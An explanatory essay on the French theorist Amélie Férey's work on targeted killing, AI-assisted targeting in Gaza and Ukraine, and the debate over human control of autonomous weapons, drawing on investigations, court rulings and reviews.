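# Amélie Férey on military ethics, AI-enabled targeting and autonomous weapons

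## Férey's career and the critique of targeted killing

Amélie Férey (born 1989) is a French political theorist who works on the ethics and law of war, with a particular interest in Israel. Much of her writing is about how states, especially liberal democracies, justify their use of violence. She began with targeted killing, a state's planned killing of a specific person who is not in its custody. Her later studies, several of them co-written, cover AI-generated targets in Gaza, human control of autonomous weapons, and the use of law and technical standards to constrain an adversary.

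Férey began studying targeted killing as a student. Her master's dissertation at the Paris university Sciences Po, *Justifier les assassinats ciblés aux Etats-Unis et en Israël* (Férey, 2013), dealt with the United States and Israel, the two countries she would study for the rest of the decade. She defended a doctorate on the same theme at Sciences Po in February 2018, under Astrid von Busekist and Ariel Colonomos. She was also a visiting researcher at the French research centre in Jerusalem and a postdoctoral researcher at IRSEM, the research institute of the French armed forces ministry. From 2021 to 2026 she headed the defence research unit of the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), whose staff page, *Amélie FÉREY*, now lists that post as a former one. She has since returned to IRSEM, where she directs data projects and institutional relations, according to the institute's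 page, *Dr. Amélie FEREY*.

Before she joined Ifri, Férey turned her thesis into a book, *Assassinats ciblés: critique du libéralisme armé* (CNRS Éditions, 2020). Targeted killing is hard to reconcile with the law of war, so the law needs explaining first.

### The rules that targeted killing strains

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians as such, so a commander may shell a barracks but may not aim at the market across the road.

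The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target, such as a barracks, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In July 2002 Israel killed Salah Shehadeh, a senior Hamas chief, and according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court of Justice hears cases on targeted killings*, 14 Palestinians died in the strike. Even someone who accepts that Shehadeh was a lawful target has to ask whether killing him was worth the other deaths that the planners should have expected.

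Signature strikes raise a problem of distinction instead. The attacker doesn't know who the people are and targets them because their behaviour or profile fits a pattern. For example, a drone operator might see armed men loading a truck at a compound that militants are known to use, and fire. The operator has no evidence beyond the pattern, and the men may be militants or villagers in a region where most men carry rifles.

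Even the name of the practice is disputed. According to a 2025 IRSEM paper, "targeted killing" suggests an act of war, while "targeted assassination" brings the act closer to homicide. The usual French term is *assassinats ciblés* ("targeted assassinations"). Israel's official term is usually translated as "targeted prevention", though the Hebrew literally means "focused thwarting".

### How liberal states came to defend it

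In July 2001 Martin Indyk, the US ambassador to Israel, said of Israel's campaign in the occupied territories that his government "is against targeted assassinations" (quoted in The Intercept, 2018). Within a few years the United States was running its own campaign of targeted killing. In her book, Férey asks how liberal states came to publicly defend a practice they had condemned as assassination.

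Emil Archambault of Durham University reviewed the book for the site La Vie des idées, first in French as *Tuer en démocratie* and then in a revised English version, *Liberal Democratic Killing* (2022). Férey's argument, as he reconstructs it, starts from liberalism's demands that law limit the executive and that the executive explain its use of force to the public. Unlike a monarch who has a rival poisoned, a liberal government that means to go on killing chosen individuals needs arguments it can state publicly. Férey calls this work legitimation and distinguishes it from justification, the more internal work of reconciling a new practice with existing legal norms.

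Until the seventeenth century, assassination was chiefly a weapon of tyrannicides against established power. Anti-state terrorists took it up in the nineteenth century. On Férey's account, Israel and the United States later recovered the technique for the state by creating a category of official, lawful killing, distinct from "political assassination", which remained illegitimate. This category also drew on strategic bombing and doctrines of preventive defence. Férey therefore treats targeted killing as a change in how states make war, not as a marginal episode.

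Archambault lists four kinds of public argument that support the category of targeted killing: traditionalist (states have always done something like this), legal (it is lawful), consequentialist (it works) and substantial (it accords with our values). Férey concludes that each of them makes the practice look necessary, although governments could have chosen otherwise.

Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead* offers some independent support for the step about naming. It argues that the move from "assassination" to "targeted killing" helped to make the practice routine in the United States and Israel, and adds that the targets now include scientists, journalists and sitting heads of state. This wider range of targets is awkward for Férey's sharp distinction between killings that a state acknowledges and defends in legal terms and those that its secret services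 carry out abroad without acknowledgement. The killing of the Hamas political leader Ismail Haniyeh by an Israeli bomb in Tehran in July 2024 moved from the second category to the first when Israel, which had initially said nothing, claimed it that December.

### What the Israeli Supreme Court decided

Férey examines the legal argument most closely. Its central document is the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment of 14 December 2006, *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, by Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch. Two human rights organisations had asked the court to declare the whole policy of targeted killing illegal. According to their figures, which the judgment sets out, Israel had killed almost three hundred members of armed organisations under the policy by the end of 2005, along with about 150 civilians near them. More than thirty attempts had failed.

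The petitioners argued that Israel, as an occupying power, should police the population by arresting suspects and trying them. They added that even if the laws of war applied, those laws recognised only combatants and civilians, and the men on Israel's lists were civilians. The state wanted a third category, the "unlawful combatant". The petitioners objected that this meant treating the same man as a combatant to kill him and as a civilian to try him.

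The court accepted the petitioners' view of the legal categories but agreed with the state about the result. It found that the laws of war applied and that customary law did not yet recognise a third status, so members of these organisations were civilians. But under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The petitioners' expert, Antonio Cassese, read "such time" narrowly, so that a fighter who has gone home is no longer a lawful target. The court read it more broadly, holding that someone who has committed himself to an armed organisation and only rests between attacks does not regain protection while he rests.

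The court then attached conditions. The army must have reliable information about the person's identity and activity. It may not kill if a less harmful means, such as arrest, is available, and the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. An independent investigation must follow the strike, and the court may review its findings. The judges denied the petition, holding that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful.

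Férey objects that this kind of reasoning turns a moral disagreement into a legal one. Once a court has found a killing lawful, people take it to be right and stop asking whether a democracy should do such things at all. That seems only half fair to the 2006 judgment, which also requires the army to arrest people rather than kill them where it can. This is a real constraint, provided someone enforces it. In *Israeli Compliance with Legal Guidelines for Targeted Killing*, Rabi and Plaw (2020) found strong evidence that Israel met the court's requirements for the strikes themselves, though they had too little information for a firm verdict on proportionality. They were more critical of the safeguards, doubting the independence of the investigating committee and finding no evidence that judicial review had taken place.

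The group of people Israel may lawfully target has meanwhile grown. In its official report on the 2014 Gaza war, the Israeli government claimed the right to attack any member of an enemy armed group, regardless of role, whereas the court had considered each person's conduct. On this record, the permission to carry out targeted killings has lasted better than the supervision of them, roughly as one would expect from Férey's argument.

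Férey notes that Israel ties its legal argument to the particular circumstances of its conflict with the Palestinians, while the United States claims a right it can exercise anywhere. Robin's *Cibler Ayman Al-Zawahiri* (2023) examines an American case, the drone strike that killed the leader of al-Qaeda in Kabul in July 2022, mainly through two of Férey's four types of argument, the legal and the moral. Lawyers immediately disagreed about whether the strike was legal. Michael Schmitt and William Casey Biggerstaff called it a textbook example of a lawful strike. Ben Saul thought it illegal, partly because fighting must reach a certain intensity to count as a war, and President Biden had declared al-Qaeda "decimated" a year earlier. Robin points out that Biden's announcement of the strike hardly mentioned international law. Biden said that justice had been delivered, which could mean that the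 world was now safer or that the dead of 2001 had been avenged. The legal argument may therefore matter less to the public than Férey's attention to courts suggests, at least when the target is famous enough.

### The lesser evil

Defenders of targeted killing can argue that the alternatives are worse, which is a better argument than that it is legal. Suppose a government has good evidence that a man is organising bombings, and he lives where no police force will arrest him. It can wait for the next bomb, send in an army, or kill him. Waiting abandons the people the government has a duty to defend, and sending in an army will probably kill many more bystanders than killing him would.

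Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of IRSEM, used Pakistan to make this point in an interview with Libération (2017). He said that Pakistan's own services wanted the American strikes, whatever they told the public, and that fewer strikes would mean more Pakistani ground operations like those of 2009, which would be far worse for civilians. He argued that drones are a lesser evil and should be compared with the real alternatives, not with peace.

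The casualty figures give this some support. Using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's counts for American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, Rabi and Plaw estimate roughly one civilian death for every four suspected militants killed. The petitioners' figures for Israel come to one for every two. Both ratios are lower than many people would expect of a ground assault on a town. But Rabi and Plaw counted everyone killed who was not known to be a civilian as a militant, which understates the civilian share of deaths where signature strikes are common.

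Férey relies less on rival numbers than on the argument that effectiveness has become a "metacriterion", a standard that silently governs all the others. In her view, debating whether targeted killing works concedes that it would be acceptable if it did, and turns a political choice into a technical one. She also declines to rest the moral question on the weapon used. Critics and defenders both talk about drones, but special forces killed Osama bin Laden, and Israel has carried out a targeted killing with a one-ton bomb dropped from an aircraft. (Archambault's review says that a strike with such a bomb led to the 2006 ruling. If he means the Shehadeh strike, that killing had a separate petition.) The publisher's blurb nevertheless opens by saying that states now make war mainly by drone.

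This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that success is enough to justify a strike. It is weaker against Jeangène Vilmer, who already argues on moral grounds. If the choice really is between a missile and an invasion, pointing out that somebody framed it that way won't save the villagers. But Férey's approach does give us a reason to check whether the alternative was really an invasion or an arrest. Colonomos, her supervisor, makes a related point in *The global targeted killings bandwagon* (2017), which is that the same suspect would face arrest and trial if he were found in the country where he planned to strike.

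The wars since 2023 give defenders of targeted killing little support. In August 2024 a retired general, Khaled Hamadeh, told L'Orient Today, in *How Israel is using targeted assassinations as cost-effective warfare in Lebanon*, that killing Hezbollah commanders was a way to avoid ground combat. Israeli troops entered Lebanon less than two months later. In Gaza the killings accompanied a ground war from the start. ICT's *The strategy of targeted killing against terrorism*, an Israeli assessment, credits the deaths of Hassan Nasrallah and other Hezbollah leaders with weakening the organisation and bringing about a ceasefire, but concedes that the harm of such killings has sometimes far outweighed the benefit. The results against Hamas are less encouraging. Michigan Public (2025) describes Haniyeh as one of the group's more moderate leaders and the more open to a ceasefire; his successor, Yahya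 Sinwar, was a hardliner. Israeli troops killed Sinwar too, in October 2024, and nearly a year later Hamas was still fighting.

### What "armed liberalism" means

In the fourth argument, from values, Férey stops analysing other people's reasons and gives her own. She holds that a liberal state rests on a "democratic ethos" of the rule of law, open debate, and a separation of powers that checks the executive. Targeted killing fits badly with all of this because officials choose the target on secret intelligence, judge the evidence themselves and carry out the sentence, and nobody hears the other side beforehand.

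Against that background, "armed liberalism" (Ifri's page translates it as "weaponized liberalism") is best read as a liberalism that has turned its own means of restraint, such as legal review and the duty to give public reasons, into means of authorising force. Férey sees a tension within liberalism that governments settled in favour of force. She does not claim that liberalism was violent all along. Grégoire Chamayou, the philosopher who wrote *Théorie du drone*, comes closer to that view, as do Michael Dillon and Julian Reid in *The Liberal Way of War*. For them the manhunt grows out of the way liberal states govern. The disagreement matters because, on Férey's view, a state could become more liberal by giving up targeted killing.

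She also disagrees with critics who say that such strikes keep weak states weak. In her view, the strikes reinforce the existing order of sovereign states by removing its challengers, especially where the host government quietly agrees. Jeangène Vilmer's description of Pakistan fits this argument well, but the 2022 strike in Kabul does not, since the Taliban government had apparently not consented.

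Archambault thinks the book largely succeeds. He finds its treatment of the 2006 ruling detailed and persuasive, and compares the book with Markus Gunneflo's *Targeted Killing* (2016), which covers the same two countries and goes further into the law. In his view, Férey's advantage is that she shows law as one form of legitimation among several. His first complaint is that Férey presents the more than forty interviews she conducted in Israel, the United States and France as the book's original contribution, but only about fifteen appear explicitly. This weakens the book less than it might, since its subject is how governments present targeted killing to the public, and speeches and judgments are good evidence of that. Interviews would have helped more in showing whether the officials believed their own arguments.

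The other complaint is that this broad book treats technology and air power too briefly, including their part in making targeted killing acceptable. Férey had a reason for this, since she had insisted that the act was new rather than the weapon. But tools can change how often an act is possible, and this is harder to ignore now than in 2020 because software can propose thousands of targets.

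## AI-generated targets in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used software to propose people and buildings in Gaza as targets, which officers then approved or rejected. In *From Ukraine to Gaza* (2024), Férey and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, then head of Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, studied this practice alongside Ukraine's use of AI against Russia. They argue that AI let armies target more people, faster and at lower cost, "with the appearance of rational justification", and did not make either war cleaner.

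They set this conclusion against two views of military technology. In the first, technology is neutral. It does the same job more efficiently, so it makes no moral difference whether an army destroys a tank with a mine or a swarm of drones. In the second, technology is "performative", meaning that it changes the job itself. An army that can find a thousand men in a day may take on missions that it would never have considered when it could find ten.

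Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde hold that the software used in Gaza was performative, not neutral, which implies that commanders gave some orders they would not have given without it. If the software had been neutral, the same commanders would have wanted to kill the same people without it and would only have taken longer.

### From data to strike

Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") deals mainly with buildings. The army's account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), describes a tool that combines many datasets and suggests objects that may be linked to an armed group, for an analyst to investigate. *A mass assassination factory*, a 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is much harsher. It cites seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, who said Habsora could generate targets almost automatically, which let the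 army strike the homes of even junior Hamas members on a massive scale. They also said the army had files on most potential targets, stating how many civilians an attack would probably kill.

Lavender estimates how likely each Gazan is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It combines data such as names and ages, phone records, social media activity, drone images and surveillance video, and looks for patterns that known members share. Frequently changing phones and being in a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member both count as signs of membership. This resembles a signature strike, except that the software attaches the pattern to a name. To turn these estimates into a list of targets, somebody has to decide how high the likelihood must be. The journalist Yuval Abraham, who revealed the system in *Lavender* (2024), again for +972 and Local Call, reported that it marked as many as 37,000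 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

The third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people on the list and alerts officers when they enter their family homes. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there than during military activity. In this sequence, Lavender marks a man using his phone records, an officer gives approval, Where's Daddy? signals that he is home, and the army bombs the house.

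### Three errors

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde call Israel's gamble on military AI disastrous and blame three sets of errors. The first concerns the data. Hamas members change phones regularly, but so do journalists, human rights activists and people displaced by the bombing, who pick up any phone they can find to call their families. This is a problem with the signs chosen to identify suspects as much as with the training data, and the war made it worse, because every new wave of displacement produced more people who behaved like suspects. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

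The second error is automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's recommendation more than they should. The two researchers say it is strong here because the officer cannot follow the system's reasoning and assumes that its calculations are more sophisticated than his own. He knows what kind of data went in, such as intercepted calls or satellite images, but not what the data contained. They borrow the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" between what technology lets people do and their limited sense of responsibility for it.

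Their evidence for overconfidence is that officers spent 20 seconds checking each human target even though the system had a 10 per cent error rate. Both numbers come from Abraham's investigation, for which he spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own normal practice, and was just long enough to make sure that the target was male. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde first present it as what officers generally did, though they later quote the editor of Local Call, who says "in some cases". The Guardian published similar testimony at the same time, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, so these are not independent witnesses. The testimony of six insiders is good evidence that such checks happened, but much weaker evidence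 of how common they were.

A hypothetical example, with numbers that come from none of these sources, shows how much depends on the length of the check. Suppose the software produces 10,000 names and 1,000 of them are wrong. Checking the list takes about 56 hours of work at 20 seconds a name. At ten minutes a name it takes about 1,667 hours, or three weeks for ten officers working eight hours a day. The short check would catch very few of the errors, because it only confirms that the target is male, and most people wrongly marked as militants are men. The longer check would help only if officers looked at the underlying intelligence, which, according to Abraham, the army didn't require. But three weeks' work for ten people is not much for an army that had just called up 300,000 reservists, so the software didn't make the short check necessary.

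Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde don't compare the 10 per cent with the error rate of human analysts, which is a gap in their argument. If analysts working alone were wrong 15 per cent of the time, Lavender would be more accurate for each name, although a much longer list would still contain more innocent people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but adds that there has been no indication of any process for correcting the model once it was in use.

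The third error is a doctrine that tolerated many civilian deaths. SiliconANGLE (2024), summarising the Guardian's interviews, reports that one source was allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking target. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the number permitted for senior commanders had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde say that the use of AI "rationalized" this doctrine, which they consider suspect under the rule of proportionality. One officer's remark to the Guardian, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, supports them. He said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

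### The weaker case of Ukraine

In Gaza a strong army used AI against a weak opponent, while in Ukraine the weaker side used it to make up for Russia's advantage in troops and weapons. AI lets a Ukrainian drone continue its mission after jamming cuts the link to its operator. It also helps analysts find Russian units by combining satellite images, drone footage and social media posts. Skykit, a mobile system built with software from the American company Palantir, produces strike plans that soldiers can carry out without contact with the chain of command. In return for their help, American companies received operational data and the right to advertise their products as tested in Ukraine.

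Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde point out that both Israel and Ukraine describe their wars as fights for survival, which makes it easier to set ethical doubts aside. But they report no mistakes in Ukraine like Lavender's. The targets they describe there are mostly soldiers and equipment, and someone who misidentifies a vehicle at the front is less likely to kill a family in its home. Their claim that AI has failed to make war cleaner therefore rests almost entirely on evidence from Gaza.

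### Firepower and results in *Iron Swords*

A year later, Férey and Pierre Néron-Bancel, a lieutenant colonel in the French army, published *Iron Swords* (2025), a study of the first year of the war. It aims to explain the campaign in military terms without judging its legitimacy. They count at least six Israeli programs, including one that calculates how to intercept rockets and another, Fire Factory, that draws up strike plans in real time. They also compare the opening of the war with earlier operations in Gaza, using figures that +972 compiled.

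| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead (2008–09) | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense (2012) | 8 | 1,500 | 187 |
| Protective Edge (2014) | 51 | 5,748 | 112 |
| Guardian of the Walls (2021) | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| Swords of Iron (first 35 days, 2023) | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

AI is only part of their explanation for the last row. The air force flew unopposed over a small territory a few minutes from its bases. It announced that it had struck 1,200 targets in the first 24 hours, helped by a list that Israeli intelligence had long kept up to date. Israel had also changed its priorities. On 9 October the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The army no longer routinely evacuated high-rise blocks or fired a light warning shot at a roof before destroying the building. It typically used unguided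 bombs against junior militants, whom officers called "garbage targets", to save on guidance kits.

Férey and Néron-Bancel find that all this produced military gains without a political result. By Israeli estimates, the army had dismantled 22 of Hamas's 24 battalions after a year and killed about 17,000 fighters, nearly half the organisation. They warn that brigade commanders reported such numbers themselves, without systematic verification. They cite an August 2025 Mediapart article in which Abraham reported that, according to Israeli military data, at least 83 per cent of the roughly 53,000 people killed were civilians. This would mean that at most about 9,000 of the dead were fighters. Hamas still governed and held hostages, and most of the hostages who had returned had done so through negotiation. By September 2024 the war had damaged or destroyed 63 per cent of Gaza's urban infrastructure.

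The study wrongly states that nearly half of the 15,000 targets were "power targets", meaning high-rise blocks and public buildings that the army strikes to put pressure on Hamas through the population. In +972 Magazine's investigation, that proportion covers only the first five days of the war, when 1,329 of 2,687 targets were power targets.

The other is an estimate of the deaths that Lavender's mistakes may have caused. Ten per cent of 37,000 names is 3,700 people, and with five others at home with each of them, the authors arrive at 18,500 civilians, which they say is roughly the death toll after 35 days. But the UN's figure for 11 November, 35 days into the war, was 11,078. The authors also assume that the army bombed everyone on the list, although it had struck only 15,000 targets of all kinds by then. And they leave out the families of men whom Lavender had identified correctly. They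 admit that the calculation is rough, and it should not serve as an estimate of how many deaths the software caused.

The 2025 study gives commanders' decisions a larger role without reversing the 2024 view. Its main criticism is that Israel extended targeted killing from senior commanders to every member of Hamas while reducing its precautions for the people around them. Férey and Néron-Bancel still think AI made this wider aim achievable, and say it was a "pipe dream" only a few years earlier.

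They also describe a failure that the 2024 article had not discussed, in which overconfidence in technology led to Israeli deaths before it led to Palestinian ones. Before 7 October, Israel's mass surveillance of Gaza had produced a great deal of data but little understanding of what Hamas intended. When a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, warned that Hamas was rehearsing a major attack, her superiors dismissed the idea, and the algorithms of the central information system blocked her report.

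### The Israeli army's reply

The army rejects most of this. In its reply, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, it denies that either Habsora or Lavender selects targets. It says Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that nobody may treat a person as a target only because his name is in it. By its account, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. The army argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

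Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that a person can approve each target and still have no meaningful control. The army's reply is a serious answer to the claim that a machine chose whom to kill without human involvement, but they don't make that claim. The army describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and both accounts could be accurate. The army doesn't give an error rate or say how long a review takes, so its reply can't settle whether the reviewers had meaningful control.

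It is also unclear whether calling Lavender a database makes much difference. UPI (2024) observed that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. There seem to have been doubts inside the army too, since the Jerusalem Post describes a report that senior officers debated the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny.

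### Software or rules of engagement

The 2021 operation is the best reason to blame the rules. The army says that it first used Habsora operationally that year, yet it struck fewer targets per day than in 2012, when it had no such system. It also took care to evacuate high-rise buildings before bombing them. So the army already had one of the main programs but did not use it to kill on nearly the scale of 2023. The changes after 7 October were in the aim of the war, the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept, and the amount of checking. Arab News reports that, according to the Guardian's sources, several people had previously discussed each target and a legal adviser had signed it off, but after 7 October superiors shouted for more targets.

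Férey and Néron-Bancel write that the commander of Unit 8200 had the objective of killing at least 50 Hamas fighters for each victim of 7 October. Hamas killed more than 1,100 people that day, so the objective implies over 55,000 dead fighters. By the study's figures, Hamas had about 35,000. The objective would therefore have produced mistakes with any technology, however accurate, because there were not enough fighters to find.

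But permission to kill every junior member of Hamas is of little use to an army that cannot name them or find their homes. The same commander had already complained about this in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. According to Abraham, he described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, and proposed a machine to remove it. This is good evidence for the "performative" view, because a senior officer wanted targets on a new scale two years before the attack. It also counts against the idea that the army merely used the software to carry out orders that grief and anger would have produced anyway.

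The rules seem to have mattered more. They explain why so many civilians died in each strike, and Israel could have tightened them in a day without removing any software. Lavender probably does more to explain why so many junior men became individual targets. It is impossible to say how many of them would have lived without it, partly because an army that accepted so many civilian deaths might have bombed whole districts instead. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde are right that AI widened the use of force in Gaza, as long as "AI" means software used by commanders who had decided to accept far more civilian deaths.

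The American use of AI in Iran raises the same question. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence and ignored warnings could also ruin a target list drawn up by hand, although a faster process leaves less time to notice either. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

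Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Israeli army gives the same assurance about Gaza, which would be true whether the human reviewed a target carefully or for 20 seconds.

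## Autonomous weapons and human control

In their 2024 article, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde conclude that the experience of Gaza and Ukraine "tends to show" that a human in the loop, a person who must approve each use of force, is not enough to guarantee meaningful control. They don't say that human approval is useless.

Their best evidence comes from software that proposes targets, while governments have mostly been arguing about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A UN group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that such a system can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Lavender does not fit this definition, because officers approved the names and air crews dropped the bombs. But the argument is still relevant to autonomous weapons, because a treaty that merely requires a person's approval may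 change very little if that approval can be nearly meaningless.

In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier in a test near Bakhmut, according to *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026). Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say such weapons have not since come into widespread use.

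### Why approval may not be control

The article's simplest reason is speed. Armies now connect sensors to weapons so closely that only seconds may pass between detection and firing, and the operator risks "drowning" in data. In 2021 the Israeli army used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and target members of Hamas. The operator lets the swarm decide how to carry out its mission, and a person supervising dozens of aircraft can't follow what each one has detected.

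This reason is stronger for some systems than for others. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, but a list of suspects' homes doesn't go out of date that fast, so the 20-second check in Gaza was the army's choice. In her solo 2026 article, de Roucy-Rochegonde explains why armies may choose speed anyway. If two powers with equally good AI fought, whichever stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other, hesitate and back down.

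More time would not solve the "black box" problem, in which AI systems sometimes produce results that their own programmers cannot explain. A program that learns from examples adjusts many internal values until its outputs fit those examples, instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Programmers who inspect those values may still not learn why a particular man received a high score. The operator is in a worse position than the programmer because he also doesn't see the underlying data. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde doubt that the operator can really use his own judgment in these conditions.

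An officer who gets a name from an analyst can ask for reasons and judge whether they make sense, and the army can discipline the analyst for carelessness. Neither is possible with a bare score, so relying on one differs from the trust commanders have always placed in people whose minds they can't inspect.

The last reason, Günther Anders's "Promethean gap", is more philosophical. Anders proposed the idea in 1956, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. In his view, people's senses of proportion and responsibility fail to keep up with their technology. An officer who approves a hundred killings in a shift, for example, is unlikely to feel a hundred times as responsible as one who approves a single killing. Anders also thought that technology imposes its own criteria, beginning with efficiency, which then displace other values. Férey similarly complained in her 2020 book that effectiveness had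 become the "metacriterion" of targeted killing.

Nobody has measured the gap that Anders diagnosed, and it may be much older than AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that defenders of continuity in warfare see a long history of growing distance between fighters and their targets, including the crossbow, which a church council wanted to ban in 1139 as hateful to God. But a crossbowman still had to choose his target. Target-generating software also distances the soldier from that choice, so Anders's idea seems to fit it better than it fits most earlier weapons.

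### Hacking, learning and spread

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde also name dangers that would remain even with a careful operator. An enemy may be able to reach AI systems through electronic warfare, even when they have few outside connections, and could then trick a drone, take it over, or poison an algorithm with altered data. A human in the loop is a poor defence against poisoned data in particular, because a corrupted recommendation may look exactly like a sound one.

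Some systems may keep learning during a mission to adapt to their surroundings. After a month of use, the weapon is no longer quite the one the army tested, and the test results the commander relied on to approve it may not hold.

The remaining worry is that AI makes weapons smaller and cheaper, and so easier for terrorist groups to acquire. According to De Roucy-Rochegonde, ten non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used them in attacks in 2025. She doesn't say how many of those drones used AI, but the figures show how fast a cheap weapon can spread, which is a reason to expect autonomous weapons to spread quickly too. A rule requiring human approval would do little to prevent this, since groups that attack civilians on purpose won't follow it, but controls on sales and components might do more.

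### What Férey wants

The article ends by calling for "urgent regulation" and says it is essential to think about arms control for the new weapons, but it doesn't say what the rules should be. The word "ban" appears in a quotation from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who in 2018 called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". The article attributes the main objections to opponents, who argue, for example, that these weapons make it easier to start a war and harder to assign blame for war crimes. It neither endorses nor rejects a ban.

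Férey returned to the subject with her co-author in October 2025, in a talk at CRASH, the research centre of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. In the announcement of the talk, *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025), the organisers warn that new technologies are "marginalizing the role of humans in the use of force". They raise the question of legal limits but do not answer it. Férey does not seem to have set out a more precise position in any interview or parliamentary hearing.

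Her co-author's views should not be used to fill this gap. De Roucy-Rochegonde was already researching autonomous weapons when she published *Deus ex machina* (2022), as Laure de Rochegonde, in an Ifri series of which Férey was deputy editor. In her 2026 article, written without Férey, she repeats much of their joint argument about speed, opacity and Anders, and goes further by arguing that AI changes the very nature of war.

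Férey's other work suggests that she more likely means regulating the use of autonomous weapons than banning them. In her book, she objected to targeted killing itself, whatever the weapon. The abuses in Gaza that she and her co-author describe happened with a human formally in charge, so a ban on weapons that act without one would not have changed whether those abuses were legal.

### A ban, the French distinction and existing law

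Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012, invites the public to sign a call for a treaty banning killer robots, but describes its policy more broadly as new international law to ensure human control over force. Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) quotes Guterres telling the General Assembly in September 2026 that killer robots have no place in tomorrow's world. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that two months later he asked states for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which suggests that he expects some weapons to remain legal under limits even though he advocates a ban.

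The moral case for a ban does not depend on machines making mistakes. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in a way that better technology can't fix. A drone that makes fewer errors than a soldier won't sway anyone who accepts this, though people who care mainly about the number of dead civilians will want to see the error rates before deciding. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde object to how people use the machines, so both groups can accept their argument.

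France distinguishes between two kinds of lethal weapon system, as EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a French student report, explains. A lethal autonomous weapon system (SALA in French) can select and engage a target without sufficient human intervention. A lethal weapon system that incorporates autonomy (SALIA) stays under effective human control. The distinction lets an army automate navigation or detection without handing over the decision to kill. A 2020 report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were of no operational interest to the armed forces, which saw AI as an aid to the human soldier.

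If the Ukrainian account is right, the first half of that judgment is now out of date. The second half may be getting harder to defend. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes a French project, Pendragon, that is due to give the army its first robotic combat unit from summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones able to carry out missions fully autonomously. This need not contradict French policy, because a robot can cross a field on its own and still need permission to fire.

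France's distinction between the two kinds of system is weak because it needs a test of effective control, which the words "sufficient" and "effective" don't provide. A government could say that a system is under human control because an officer intervenes, even if he spends only seconds on each name. Férey objects that such an intervention doesn't by itself amount to human control.

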